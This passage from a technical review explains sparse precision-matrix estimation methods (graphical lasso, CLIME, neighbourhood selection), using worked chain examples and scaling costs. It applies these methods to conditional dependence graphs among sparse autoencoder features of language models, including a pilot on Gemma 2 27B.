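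In the tests of Friedman and colleagues, a problem with 1,000 variables took about a minute even when the true graph was dense. A weakness of the algorithm is that it works on $W$ and computes $\hat\Theta$ only at the end. Mazumder and Hastie (2011), in *The Graphical Lasso*, warn that the resulting $\hat\Theta$ may not be the inverse of $W$, and that the algorithm sometimes fails to converge when it starts from the solution for another $\lambda$. Multiplying the two matrices is a useful check, since the product should be close to the identity.

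### A false edge in the chain

Suppose an analyst has unlimited data from the chain, so that $S$ equals the true covariance matrix, and sets $\lambda = 0.1$. The algorithm then takes these steps:

| Feature updated | Coefficients | New fitted correlations |
|---|---|---|
| C | A: 0, B: 0.70 | A–C 0.56, B–C 0.70 |
| A | B: 0.63, C: 0.10 | A–B 0.70, A–C 0.54 |
| B | A: 0.45, C: 0.45 | A–B 0.70, B–C 0.70 |
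| C again | A: 0.10, B: 0.63 | A–C 0.54, B–C 0.70 |

The first regression gives the right answer. B alone accounts for 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 of the A–C correlation of 0.64, and the shortfall of 0.08 is smaller than $\lambda$, so A's coefficient is zero. Neighbourhood selection stops here, so it avoids the next mistake. The second regression uses the updated $W$, in which the B–C correlation has fallen to 0.7, so B alone now accounts for only 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. The shortfall of 0.15 exceeds $\lambda$, and C is mistakenly given a coefficient of 0.10.

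After the fourth step nothing changes. The fitted correlations are 0.7, 0.7 and 0.54, and the false A–C edge has a partial correlation of (0.54 − 0.49)/0.51 ≈ 0.10. For any $\lambda$ up to 0.6, the numerator of that fraction is

$$(0.64-\lambda) - (0.8-\lambda)^2 = \lambda(0.6-\lambda),$$

which is positive until $\lambda$ reaches 0.6.

| $\lambda$ | Partial correlation A–B | Partial correlation A–C |
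|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.54 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.13 |
| 0.4 | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| 0.6 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

Among positive penalties, only those from 0.6 up to just below 0.8 give the right graph, and at those penalties the true links have lost more than two thirds of their strength. The false edge appears even without sampling noise. More data still help indirectly, because less noise lets an analyst use a smaller $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 0.01$ the false partial correlation is only 0.016, so a cut-off on small values would remove it, but an analyst who counts every nonzero entry as an edge would still include A–C.

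Raising the penalty can also add an edge, so the graph at a higher penalty is not always a subgraph of the one at a lower penalty. In the table, the A–C edge is absent at a penalty of zero and present at 0.1.

### When the zeros are right

To see why the chain fails, suppose both direct correlations are $\rho$ instead of 0.8. The penalty lowers each by $\lambda$, so the A–C correlation explained by B falls from $\rho^2$ to $(\rho-\lambda)^2$, a loss of about $2\rho\lambda$ when $\lambda$ is small. The fitted A–C correlation can differ from the observed one by at most $\lambda$. If $\rho$ is above one half, the loss is larger than $\lambda$, and the algorithm adds a false edge between A and C to make up the difference.

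Ravikumar and colleagues generalise this to any graph with their *irrepresentability condition*. Let $E$ contain the true edges and the diagonal entries, and let $\Gamma = \Sigma\otimes\Sigma$ (the Kronecker product, which has one row and one column for each pair of features). The condition requires some $\alpha > 0$ such that, for every pair $e$ without an edge,

$$\big\|\Gamma_{eE}\,(\Gamma_{EE})^{-1}\big\|_1 \le 1-\alpha.$$

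The vector inside the norm contains the coefficients from regressing the product of the two features in $e$ on the products for the true edges and the squared features. In the chain, the best prediction of $AC$ is $\rho\,AB + \rho\,BC - \rho^2B^2$. The absolute coefficients sum to $\rho(2+\rho)$, which is below 1 only if $\rho$ is below 0.414. At $\rho = 0.8$ the sum is 2.24. The condition is somewhat stricter than necessary for the chain because it also counts the coefficient on $B^2$, whose entry is not penalized.

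Ravikumar and colleagues derive the same limit of 0.414 for a star, in which one hub links to three other features. In a diamond, every pair of the four features except 1 and 4 has an edge, and 1 and 4 each have a correlation of $\rho$ with both 2 and 3. The condition fails for this graph when $\rho$ is above 0.202, and Meinshausen showed earlier that the graphical lasso itself gets the graph wrong above about 0.23, whatever the sample size. The method can therefore fail at ordinary correlations when two features share several neighbours, as related SAE features may well do.

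If the condition holds and $\lambda$ is suitable, a large enough sample gives a graph with no false edges, with high probability. For data with Gaussian-like tails, finding every true edge as well takes a number of independent observations of the order of

$$\left(d^2 + \frac{1}{\theta_{\min}^2}\right)\log p,$$

where $p$ is the number of features, $d$ is the largest number of nonzero entries in any row of the true precision matrix, and $\theta_{\min}$ is the smallest nonzero entry off the diagonal. The dependence on $p$ is mild. Going from 1,000 to 131,072 features raises the logarithm from 6.9 to 11.8. Hubs are expensive, since a single feature with 100 neighbours makes $d^2$ about 10,000, although Ravikumar and colleagues suspect that the square is an artefact of their proof.

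The formula describes how the required sample size grows, but it is useless for choosing one. With the theorem's constants, even 131,072 independent Gaussian features, which have no edges to find, would need more than 230 million observations. The guarantee is weaker still for rare features. One factor in the constants is more than 3,000 times larger for on/off features that fire on 0.1 per cent of tokens than for Gaussian features. The theorem gives a number of observations that is sufficient, and the method may work with far fewer.

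### Cost at the scale of an SAE

A dense matrix for 131,072 features takes 131,072² × 8 bytes, or about 137 gigabytes, in double precision, and a solver that stores $S$ alongside $W$ or $\Theta$ needs twice that. Each factorisation of such a matrix, the usual way to get its determinant or inverse, takes time proportional to the cube of its width. Mazumder and Hastie (2011), in *Exact Covariance Thresholding into Connected Components for large-scale Graphical Lasso*, wrote that the total running time of the solvers of the time scaled between $p^3$ and $p^4$ for $p$ variables, and considered them almost impractical much beyond 2,000 variables. If a solver takes a minute on 1,000 variables and its running time grows cubically, it would take more than four years on 131,072. Newer hardware is much faster, but doubling the dictionary still multiplies the time by at least eight.

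Computing $S$ takes relatively few operations. A token with 134 active features contributes about 18,000 products to $X^\top X$, whereas it would contribute 17 billion if the table were dense.

Mazumder and Hastie found a way to divide the problem without changing its solution. Their method links two features whenever $|S_{ij}| > \lambda$, then finds the connected components, which are the groups of features joined by paths of links. The graphical lasso solution at that $\lambda$ has the same components, so an analyst can solve each one separately. This works because the optimality conditions allow the fitted covariance of two features with no direct dependency to differ from their sample covariance by up to $\lambda$. Features in different components have $|S_{ij}| \leq \lambda$, so their fitted covariance can be zero, and a solution made of separate blocks satisfies every condition. Witten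 and Friedman had already used a special case of this rule, which removes features whose covariances with all others are at most $\lambda$ in absolute value.

The thresholded graph and the graphical lasso graph have the same connected components, but their edges can differ. In the chain at $\lambda = 0.62$, the thresholded graph includes the edge A–C because its value, 0.64, is above the cut-off, while the graphical lasso omits it. Both graphs put A, B and C in one component.

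The savings depend on the size of the largest component. On a dataset of 2,000 genes, Mazumder and Hastie ran the algorithm of Friedman and colleagues for ten values of $\lambda$. Splitting cut the total time from 3,866 seconds to 0.02 when the largest component averaged five genes, and from 13,214 seconds to 413 when it averaged 727. With splitting, they could also handle 24,481 genes in about 15 seconds per value of $\lambda$, but only at penalties high enough to keep the largest component at around 460 genes. *Scalable Computation of Regularized Precision Matrices via Stochastic Optimization* (2015) describes a related splitting rule as useful only if the largest component is small compared with $p$.

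SAE features may not split so easily. A single path between two groups merges them, and rare features create such paths by accident. Two features that each fire on five tokens and share one of them have a correlation of about 0.2. Raising $\lambda$ until the components fit in memory gets around this, but then the available memory determines the penalty, and every edge between components disappears. The theorem also implies that the graphical lasso always gives the same groups as thresholding the correlations, with all the faults of that method, and that conditioning on other features only changes the edges within each group.

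### Solvers for larger problems

Newer solvers save computation by concentrating on the entries that are likely to be nonzero. *Sparse Inverse Covariance Matrix Estimation Using Quadratic Approximation* (2013) introduced QUIC, which updates only a "free set" of entries and leaves the rest at zero. On a dataset of 1,869 genes, the free set shrank from 3.5 million entries to fewer than 120,000 in the first iteration. QUIC was the fastest method tested when $\lambda$ was large and the solution sparse, but two others were faster when $\lambda$ was small.

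Hsieh, Sustik and colleagues introduced its successor, BigQUIC, in *BIG & QUIC*. They report that existing methods could not go beyond 20,000 variables, while BigQUIC can solve problems with a million on one machine with bounded memory. A dictionary of 131,072 features is well within that range. *Communication-Avoiding Optimization Methods for Distributed Massive-Scale Sparse Inverse Covariance Estimation* (2017) compared BigQUIC with HP-CONCORD, which runs on many machines at once. On random graphs, HP-CONCORD was about ten times faster and recovered the graph more accurately. On chain graphs, it reached 1.28 million variables.

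These were planted graphs with few edges, and the chain tests used only 100 observations. The solution for an SAE dictionary at a low $\lambda$ could be much denser, which would remove much of the advantage. A faster solver for the same objective still returns the false edge in the chain, because that edge is part of the exact solution.

### CLIME

Cai and colleagues change the objective. Their estimator, CLIME, looks for the matrix $\Omega$ with the smallest sum of absolute entries that is still nearly an inverse of $S$:

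$$\min \sum_{i,j}|\Omega_{ij}| \quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_{i,j}\,|(S\Omega - I)_{ij}| \le \lambda.$$

CLIME estimates each column of $\Omega$ by solving a separate linear program, so different machines can work on different columns independently. Each pair of features gets two estimates, one from each feature's column. If they differ, CLIME keeps the one with the smaller absolute value. When $S$ is singular, Cai and colleagues add a small constant to its diagonal to give the solver a starting point.

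In the chain with unlimited data and $\lambda = 0.1$, CLIME's column for C is (0, −1.72, 2.28), with an exact zero for A. Its partial correlation of A and B is 0.60, close to the true 0.62, and it gives the right graph for every $\lambda$ below about 0.44. CLIME avoids the false edge between A and C because it compares $\Omega$ with $S$ directly and does not have to reproduce the A–C correlation from links that the penalty has already weakened.

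The general guarantee also requires setting all entries below a cut-off in absolute value to zero. The signs of all entries are then correct with high probability if the true nonzero entries are more than twice the cut-off in absolute value. The theorem does not require irrepresentability, but the cut-off depends on the largest column sum of absolute values in the true precision matrix, which an analyst doesn't know. CLIME also has a better error bound for heavy-tailed data with only a limited number of finite moments. Its bound still grows with the square root of $\log p$, while the graphical lasso's grows with a power of $p$.

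In simulations with 100 observations and random graphs of 30 to 200 variables, CLIME set 77 to 95 per cent of the true zeros to zero, compared with 65 to 75 per cent for the graphical lasso. Held-out likelihood determined the penalty for both methods, so the gap partly reflects how well that criterion suits each one. Overall estimation error differed little, and the graphical lasso had the lower error on some of the random graphs. These graphs are also much smaller than an SAE dictionary, for which CLIME would have to solve 131,072 linear programs with 131,072 unknowns each.

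### Network deconvolution

A method from computational biology tries to remove indirect links without a penalty. Feizi, Marbach and colleagues (2013), in *Network deconvolution as a general method to distinguish direct dependencies in networks*, treat the observed correlations as the combined effect of direct links and all the indirect paths that those links create. Let $G$ be the correlation matrix with zeros on its diagonal and $D$ the matrix of direct links. Then

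$$G = D + D^2 + D^3 + \cdots = D(I-D)^{-1}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad D = G(I+G)^{-1}.$$

Since $I+G$ is the correlation matrix, the off-diagonal entries of $D$ are those of the precision matrix with the sign reversed. For the true chain, they include the correct zero. But the infinite sum converges only if the eigenvalues of $D$ lie between −1 and 1, and one of the chain's eigenvalues is −5.9. Halving all the correlations first would bring the eigenvalues into range, but A–C would then score 0.24, against 0.40 for the real links. The formula also gives no exact zeros on sample data, so an analyst must choose a cut-off. Feizi, Marbach and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigendum*, replaced six incorrect performance figures and reported that the corrected ones were more favourable to their method.

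## Estimating the graph one feature at a time

The graphical lasso puts a false edge in the A–B–C chain because its regressions use correlations that the penalty has already weakened. *Neighbourhood selection* runs one lasso regression per feature on the observed data, and no regression affects another. *High-dimensional graphs and variable selection with the Lasso* (Meinshausen and Bühlmann, 2006) introduced it as a less computationally demanding way to find the zeros of a large precision matrix.

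### One regression per feature

The *neighbourhood* of a feature is the smallest set of other features whose values, once known, leave the rest with no further information about it. For Gaussian data, these are the features with nonzero coefficients when the feature is regressed on all the others, so finding them is a variable selection problem.

For feature $a$, the lasso finds the coefficients that minimise

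$$\frac{1}{2n}\big\|X_a - X_{-a}\beta\big\|_2^2 + \lambda\sum_k|\beta_k|,$$

where $X_a$ is the feature's column and $X_{-a}$ contains all the other columns, each scaled to variance 1. (Meinshausen and Bühlmann omit the factor ½, so their $\lambda$ is twice this one. The version here matches the scale of the graphical lasso penalty.) If $r$ is the part of $X_a$ that the regression leaves unexplained, the solution satisfies

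$$\operatorname{cov}(X_k, r) = \lambda\,\operatorname{sign}(\beta_k)\ \text{ if } \beta_k\neq 0, \qquad |\operatorname{cov}(X_k, r)|\le\lambda\ \text{ if } \beta_k = 0.$$

Take the chain with unlimited data, and suppose the regression for A uses only B. The first condition gives $0.8-\beta_B=\lambda$, so $\beta_B = 0.8-\lambda$. C stays out if its covariance with the residual is at most $\lambda$. That covariance is

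$$0.64 - 0.8\,(0.8-\lambda) = 0.8\lambda,$$

which is below $\lambda$ for every $\lambda$ above zero. The regression for C is the mirror image of this one, and the regression for B gives A and C a coefficient of $(0.8-\lambda)/1.64$ each. Neighbourhood selection therefore finds the right graph at every penalty between 0 and 0.8, while the graphical lasso needs a penalty of at least 0.6.

To get a strength for each edge, Krämer, Schäfer and Boulesteix, in *Regularized estimation of large-scale gene association networks using graphical Gaussian models*, take the square root of the product of the two coefficients for a pair and give it their common sign. If the signs disagree, the estimate is zero. In the chain, this gives:

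| $\lambda$ | A–B, neighbourhood selection | A–C, neighbourhood selection | A–C, graphical lasso |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 0.43 | 0 | 0.13 |
| 0.4 | 0.31 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.6 | 0.16 | 0 | 0 |

The true partial correlation of A and B is 0.62, so neighbourhood selection also underestimates the strength of real links, by about as much as the graphical lasso does. Unlike the graphical lasso, it does not add an extra edge to compensate for this shrinkage.

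### The AND and OR rules

Each pair of features has two coefficients, one from each feature's regression, and one can be zero when the other isn't. Meinshausen and Bühlmann give two rules for deciding whether to draw an edge. The AND rule requires both coefficients to be nonzero, and the OR rule requires at least one to be.

The two regressions often disagree about an edge when one feature has a strong neighbour and a weak one. Suppose the B–C correlation is 0.3 instead of 0.8, which lowers the A–C correlation to 0.24. At $\lambda = 0.2$, the regression for C gives B a coefficient of 0.1. The regression for B gives A a coefficient of 0.6. C's covariance with the residual is then only 0.156, which is below $\lambda$, so its coefficient is zero. The AND rule therefore misses the true B–C edge, while the OR rule keeps it. Both regressions include this edge only when $\lambda$ is below about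 0.14.

The OR rule has the opposite weakness, since a mistake in either regression adds a false edge. The AND rule's protection against false edges is limited because both regressions use the same sample correlation between the two features, so they tend to make the same mistake. Meinshausen and Bühlmann found that the differences between the rules were small in practice and proved that they vanish as the sample grows.

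### When the neighbourhoods are right

That proof covers independent Gaussian observations and depends on several assumptions about the true graph. The most restrictive one is *neighbourhood stability*. Take a feature $a$ and another feature $b$ that has no edge to it. Regress $b$ on the neighbours of $a$, without a penalty, and add up the coefficients after reversing the sign of any that belong to a negative neighbour of $a$:

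$$S_a(b) = \sum_{k\,\in\,\text{ne}(a)} \operatorname{sign}\!\big(\theta^a_k\big)\,\theta^b_k.$$

Here $\theta^a_k$ and $\theta^b_k$ are the coefficients of neighbour $k$ in the regressions for $a$ and $b$. The assumption is that $|S_a(b)|$ stays below some constant smaller than 1 for every such pair. In the chain, $S_A(C) = 0.8$, the same 0.8 that multiplied $\lambda$ in the calculation above. When $|S_a(b)|$ exceeds 1, the shortfall exceeds the penalty and $b$ enters the regression by mistake. Meinshausen and Bühlmann prove that in that case the probability of avoiding false neighbours goes to zero as the sample grows.

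Any graph without cycles satisfies the assumption, including the star, for which the graphical lasso's guarantee holds only up to a correlation of 0.414. Graphs with cycles can violate it. In the diamond, features 1 and 4 have no edge between them, but each has a correlation of $\rho$ with features 2 and 3. If 2 and 3 are uncorrelated, the sum for features 1 and 4 is $2\rho$, so neighbourhood selection can recover the graph up to $\rho = 0.5$, compared with about 0.23 for the graphical lasso. At $\rho = 0.6$, the false edge 1–4 appears at every penalty below 0.72, and above that features 1 and 4 have no edges at all. More data don't remove the false edge, and neither does the AND rule, because the regressions for features 1 and 4 each select the other feature.

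Another assumption rules out features that the others predict almost perfectly. *Principled Inference in Dense High-Dimensional Linear Models via Local Conditional Sparsity* (2026), which uses the same regressions as a first step, similarly requires the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix to stay above a positive constant. If two SAE features have a correlation of 0.99, that eigenvalue is at most 0.01.

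The required sample size depends on the strength of the weakest link and the size of the largest neighbourhood. If no feature has more than a fixed number of neighbours, finding links half as strong takes slightly more than four times as many observations. If the largest neighbourhood grows with the square root of the sample size, it takes more than sixteen times as many. The number of features matters much less and can grow as any fixed power of the number of observations. These are growth rates with unknown constants, so an analyst can't use them to work out how many tokens to collect.

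Meinshausen and Bühlmann simulated 600 observations from a graph with 1,000 variables and 1,747 edges, in which no variable had more than four neighbours. They adjusted the penalties so that the AND and OR rules returned the same number of edges. Each rule found 1,109 true edges and two false ones, and 907 of the true edges were common to both. In a smaller test with 40 observations of 30 variables, the AND rule found an average of 14.1 true edges without a false one, and the OR rule found 11.4. Forward selection, an older method that adds one edge at a time, found 0.6.

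When they also added some long-tailed noise to the Gaussian data, the share of false edges rose by only about half a percentage point. SAE activations are much further from Gaussian than this noisy data. Bhalla and colleagues consider Gaussian methods, including neighbourhood selection, misspecified for SAE features and expect them to give inconsistent estimates of the graph.

### Choosing the penalty

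Analysts often choose a lasso penalty by *cross-validation*, which tries several values and keeps the one that best predicts held-out data. Meinshausen and Bühlmann prove that the best penalty for prediction can give the wrong graph. In their example, only two variables depend on each other and the rest are noise. As the number of variables grows, the probability that this penalty gives the wrong neighbourhood goes to 1, because it gives some noise variables small nonzero coefficients. These coefficients barely harm the predictions, but each one adds a false edge to the graph.

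They suggest choosing the penalty from the sample size and the number of features $p$. On the scale used here, for standardised features, their formula is

$$\lambda = \frac{z}{\sqrt n},$$

where $z$ is the value that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds with probability $\alpha/(2p^2)$. With $p = 131{,}072$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, $z$ is about 6.98, so a million independent tokens give a penalty of 0.007. If dependence within long documents reduces these to 91,000 effective observations, the penalty should be 0.023.

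With this choice, the probability that the estimated graph joins any two separate components of the true graph is at most $\alpha$. This doesn't limit the number of false edges within a component. If most SAE features belong to one large component, as seems likely, the guarantee covers very little of the graph.

Krämer and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which this formula produced too many edges, so they used cross-validation instead, but the lasso still selected too many edges on sparse graphs. The adaptive lasso gave sparser results. It fits the lasso once, then again with a penalty on each coefficient that is inversely proportional to the size of that coefficient's first estimate. Large coefficients therefore shrink less, small ones are more likely to become zero, and features whose first estimate was zero stay out.

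Both versions produced very complex graphs on data with repeated measurements, where the observations were not independent. Token data may cause the same problem, because neighbouring rows often come from the same document.

### Cost and candidate screening

No regression depends on another's result, so they can run in parallel on any number of machines. According to Meinshausen and Bühlmann, one regression takes on the order of $np\min(n,p)$ operations, which is about $1.7\times10^{16}$ for a million tokens ($n$) and 131,071 predictors ($p$). Even if each regression took only ten seconds, which is unlikely at this size, all 131,072 would take 15 days on one processor. Using a thousand processors would reduce that to 22 minutes.

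*Screening* makes each regression smaller by first choosing a short list of candidate neighbours for the target feature. With 100 candidates, the regression needs only their 100 × 100 covariance matrix and their covariances with the target. Screening usually selects the features with the strongest marginal correlations with the target, so it leaves out any direct neighbour whose marginal correlation is weak.

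Luo, Song and Witten (2014), in *Sure Screening for Gaussian Graphical Models*, prove that a cut-off on correlations keeps all the true edges with high probability, as long as every true edge has a large enough marginal correlation. The minimum may shrink as the sample grows, but more slowly than $1/\sqrt n$. They tested three kinds of planted graph with 200 variables, setting the cut-off to let through a target share of the pairs without an edge:

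| Target share of unconnected pairs kept | True edges lost, 100 observations | True edges lost, 1,000 observations |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 54–69% | 18–27% |
| 10% | 36–49% | 12–17% |
| 50% | 15–21% | 5–7% |

For an SAE with 131,072 features, keeping 1 per cent of the unconnected pairs would leave about 1,300 candidates per feature. Even long candidate lists can therefore miss many true edges. However, in the same kinds of graph with 50 observations, Luo and colleagues found little difference in accuracy between thresholding, the graphical lasso and neighbourhood selection. Nearly all the largest correlations belonged to true edges, so thresholding selected few indirect pairs. It would do worse in a graph with many strong indirect correlations, such as the chain.

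Two features can also share an edge when their marginal correlation is zero. For example, independent features A and C share an edge if both contribute to $B = 0.6A + 0.6C$ plus noise. Correlation screening removes this edge however much data there is. It is also likely to remove edges between SAE features that never fire together, since two such features that each fire on 0.1 per cent of tokens have a correlation of only −0.001.

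Screening can also add false edges. If the example also has a fourth feature, $D = 0.5B + 0.5C$ plus enough noise to give it a variance of 1, then D has a correlation of 0.3 with A but no direct dependence on it given B and C. A cut-off of 0.1 removes C from the regression for A, and an unpenalised regression on B and D then gives D a coefficient of −0.5. The regression for D still includes B and C, so it correctly gives A a coefficient of zero. The AND rule therefore removes the false A–D edge, while the OR rule keeps it. Neither rule can restore the A–C edge, because screening removes A and C from each other's regressions.

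The same problem occurs in other fields. *Considering causality in the construction of molecular signatures of lifestyle exposures* (2026) simulates a lasso that predicts an exposure, such as a diet, from molecular measurements. According to its theory, the lasso should select 11 measurements in a large enough sample, but only 5 of those 11 if a screening step first removes measurements not significantly associated with the exposure.

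*Prior-informed conditional Gaussian graphical models* (2026), a paper on protein networks, proposes a milder screen. By default, the screen removes only pairs whose correlations are in the weakest fifth, and it never removes a pair supported by earlier biological evidence. An analyst of SAE features could similarly exempt pairs whose decoder directions overlap, or keep a random sample of low-correlation pairs to see how often the regression selects one.

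### A pilot on Gemma 2 27B

Researchers used lasso regression to relate a network's outputs to one another before they used it on SAE features. *Neural Dependencies Emerging from Learning Massive Categories* (2022) applied it to image classifiers, predicting the score for one category from the scores for the others.

A pilot study then applied neighbourhood selection to SAE features. Its author tried single layers of several models, from GPT-2 small to Google's Gemma 2 27B, and published results for layer 10 of the latter, using an SAE with 131,072 features. The texts were random sequences from FineWeb, a large collection of web pages. The procedure had five steps:

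1. Sample the activations of each feature.
2. Correlate the features, test each correlation for significance, and keep the strongest candidates for each feature.
3. Run a lasso regression for each feature on its candidates, trying a range of penalties.
4. Join the results with the AND rule.
5. Repeat the process on 30 random samples, each with a control in which the values of every feature are shuffled separately.

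Shuffling breaks every dependence between features, so any edges in a control arise by chance. The author counted how many edges appeared in at least a given number of samples:

| Minimum number of samples | Edges in real data | Edges expected by chance | Estimated share of false edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 204,609 | 196,273 | 96% |
| 2 | 57,047 | 1,981 | 3.5% |
| 3 | 31,429 | 110 | 0.35% |
| 5 | 15,165 | 1 | 0.007% |
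| 10 | 5,286 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 1,389 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 | 302 | 0 | 0 |

The first row makes the method look worse than it is, because chance edges differ between samples and accumulate over the 30 samples, while a real edge that recurs is counted only once. The counts imply that one real sample gave between 12,000 and 16,000 edges on average and one shuffled sample about 6,600. By this estimate, about half the edges from a single sample were due to chance, which is still far too many to trust a single run.

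The screening test may be one source of these chance edges. It used the Fisher transformation, which makes the correlations of Gaussian data approximately normal but can fail badly for rare features. The setting was 200 activation samples per feature. If that means 200 firings, an average feature needs about 196,000 tokens, and two independent features would be expected to fire together 0.2 times. If they do so three times, their correlation is more than six standard deviations above zero under the test, which implies a probability below one in a billion. The true probability is about one in 800, so each feature could have more than 150 chance candidates. The shuffled controls went through the same screening, so the false-edge estimate based on them accounts for this error.

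The author set a limit of 10 per cent on the estimated share of false edges and kept the 57,047 edges that appeared at least twice. That is an average of 0.87 edges per feature, so at least 17,000 features had none. The estimated share of false edges, 3.5 per cent, is an average over the whole graph. If chance edges were spread evenly over all 8.6 billion pairs, only about two would appear in two or more shuffled samples, yet 1,981 did. Some pairs are evidently much more prone to chance edges than others, and the share of false edges among those pairs could be well above 3.5 per cent.

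### What the components contained

The author inspected only the 302 edges that appeared in all 30 samples. They joined 227 features, of which 98 formed one large component. Most of the tiny components were near-duplicate features with very similar directions, and the author left these out of the analysis. Four components of intermediate size had recognisable themes:

| Number of features | Theme |
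|---|---|
| 9 | Possessive pronouns, with some context |
| 9 | Forms of "to be", with descriptive context |
| 7 | "Which", "who" or "that" followed by a verb |
| 5 | "Has been", alone or before particular words |

The large component was harder to interpret. An algorithm for finding densely connected groups divided it into communities, many of which contained a feature that didn't fit the community's theme. One community consisted of features for the number 2 as a prefix in different contexts. Others mixed technical jargon, legal language, code, formatting and names.

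The themes are mostly grammatical, perhaps because of the selection rule. An edge can appear in all 30 samples only if both features fire often enough in each, which favours features for common words. Features for rarer subjects may have equally strong links that appear in only a few samples. The author calls the requirement of 30 appearances extreme and hopes to refine the procedure enough to use all 57,047 edges with confidence.

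The strength of those 57,047 edges was only weakly related to the similarity between the directions of the features they connect, so the graph contains information that comparing directions would miss. But the edges may not be direct, because the shuffled controls test only whether two features are related, not whether they remain related after accounting for the other features. A false edge between A and C in the chain would pass this test as easily as a true edge between A and B, because shuffling destroys both correlations.

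The write-up makes a similar point about screening and describes the result as a refinement of the correlations "in the direction of linear dependence". It also warns that SAE activations are not Gaussian, so the method does not recover a true precision matrix. Stability across samples of the same dataset does not show that the features are faithful to the model. Several settings still need systematic testing, and each real sample had only one shuffled control.

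Coherent themes are also weak evidence of direct dependence, because simpler methods find them too. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (Deng, Hu and colleagues) grouped SAE features by how they fired together on a handful of prompts, without conditioning on other features. It found components for concepts such as countries and for relations such as "capital city". Ablating a component changed the model's output in predictable ways, and amplifying it produced counterfactual answers. The pilot did not intervene on its components, so their effect on the model is unknown. It also did not try the procedure on a planted graph, a test that would show how many of the recurring edges are direct.

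### Graphs from two collections of text

*Conditional Dependence Structure in Sparse Autoencoder Features*, a paper listed by the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), similarly combines screening, one lasso regression per feature and resampling-based controls. The screening uses the features' *support*, which normally means the set of tokens on which a feature fires. The paper uses SAEs from Gemma Scope, Google's open collection for its Gemma models, and compares graphs from FineWeb with graphs from WMDP-bio, the biology part of a benchmark on hazardous knowledge.

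According to its abstract, the graphs are sparse, modular and stable under resampling, and many neighbourhoods link features with related meanings. Some of the structure appears in both datasets and some is specific to one. The pilot used only FineWeb, which did not allow this comparison. Shared structure is less likely to come from the peculiarities of one dataset, but it could still reflect patterns common to most English text, such as the grammatical themes in the pilot.

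The abstract also reports that neither the similarity of decoder directions nor raw activation correlations explain the graphs well. The correlation result is more relevant to direct dependence, because if the regressions mostly returned the strongest correlations, conditioning would add little beyond thresholding them. A graph of direct dependencies should sometimes drop a strong correlation and keep a weaker one. But screening errors and badly chosen penalties can also make a graph differ from the correlations, and some of these errors would recur in every sample. The abstract gives no edge counts or error rates, so its graphs cannot be compared with the pilot's in size or reliability.

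## What a missing edge means when activations are not Gaussian

Without the Gaussian assumption, a zero in the precision matrix still means zero partial correlation, but it no longer means conditional independence. Nordhausen and Tyler (2014), in *A cautionary note on robust covariance plug-in methods*, point out that neither property then implies the other. Features that depend on each other directly can therefore have no edge between them, and conditionally independent features can have one even with unlimited data.

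Both errors come from the way partial correlation removes the influence of other features, which is to subtract the best straight-line prediction. Let $g_A(B)$ be the gap between the true average of A at a given value of B and the straight-line prediction of A, and define $g_C(B)$ in the same way. The covariance of the two residuals is then

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{cov}(A, C \mid B)\big]}_{\text{average dependence at fixed } B} \;+\; \underbrace{\operatorname{cov}\big(g_A(B),\, g_C(B)\big)}_{\text{curvature}}.$$

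In Gaussian data the averages lie on a straight line, so the curvature part is zero. The covariance of A and C is also the same at every value of B, so if its average is zero, it is zero at every value of B. Neither property has to hold when activations are mostly zero.

### A false edge from a curved relation

Suppose B takes the values 0, 1 and 2 equally often. A and C are on/off features, and each fires with probability 0.1 when B is 0 or 1 and 0.9 when B is 2. Given B, they fire independently, so they have no direct dependence. An SAE can easily produce a jump like this, because its threshold keeps a feature at zero until the input matches the feature strongly enough.

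| Value of B | True average of A | Straight-line prediction | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | −0.03 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.37 | −0.27 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.13 |

C has the same gaps, so the residuals of A and C tend to be both positive when B is 0 or 2 and both negative when B is 1. Their covariance is 0.036 and each has a variance of 0.126, which gives a partial correlation of 0.28. The ordinary correlation of A and C is 0.61, so conditioning on B has removed only about half of the correlation, even though B explains all of the dependence between A and C.

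A larger sample only makes the false edge look more certain. Neighbourhood selection includes it at every penalty below 0.475, and a penalty that high removes 70 per cent of B's coefficient. *Covariate-adjusted statistical dependence representation through partial copulas* (Justus and Vieira, 2026) gives a more extreme case. Two variables each equal $Z^2$ plus independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$, where $Z$ is a standard Gaussian variable. Neither correlates with $Z$, so a linear adjustment for $Z$ does nothing. The two variables are conditionally independent given $Z$, but their partial correlation is $2/(2+\sigma^2)$, which is 0.95 when $\sigma^2 = 0.1$.

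To remove the false edge, one can replace B with two on/off columns, one for B = 1 and one for B = 2. The regression for A then becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[A \mid B] = 0.1 + 0\cdot\mathbf{1}[B=1] + 0.8\cdot\mathbf{1}[B=2],$$

which fits all three averages exactly. The gaps disappear and the partial correlation falls to zero. A real activation takes many values, so an analyst would have to cut it into levels, and any bend within a level would remain.

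Replacing the values with ranks doesn't help here. The three levels of B are equally common, so their ranks are evenly spaced and the partial correlation stays at 0.28. *The Ranges of Limiting Values of Some Partial Correlations under Conditional Independence* (Korn, 1984) showed that partial Spearman and Kendall rank correlations need not approach zero under conditional independence.

This error cannot occur when the pair's relation to the other features is linear, as it is in some non-Gaussian data. Baba and Sibuya (2005), in *Equivalence of Partial and Conditional Correlation Coefficients*, found families of non-Gaussian distributions for which the partial correlation equals the correlation at fixed values of the other variables. In one family, the variables have a fixed sum and are all negatively correlated with each other.

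### A missed edge from an exclusive-or

Suppose A and C are independent features that each fire on half the tokens. B fires when exactly one of them does (exclusive-or), except that a random 10 per cent of its values are flipped. All three pairwise correlations are zero, so the precision matrix is diagonal and the graph has no edges. Yet A and C together predict B correctly 90 per cent of the time. The correlation between A and C is also −0.8 on tokens where B fires and +0.8 on the rest, which averages to zero.

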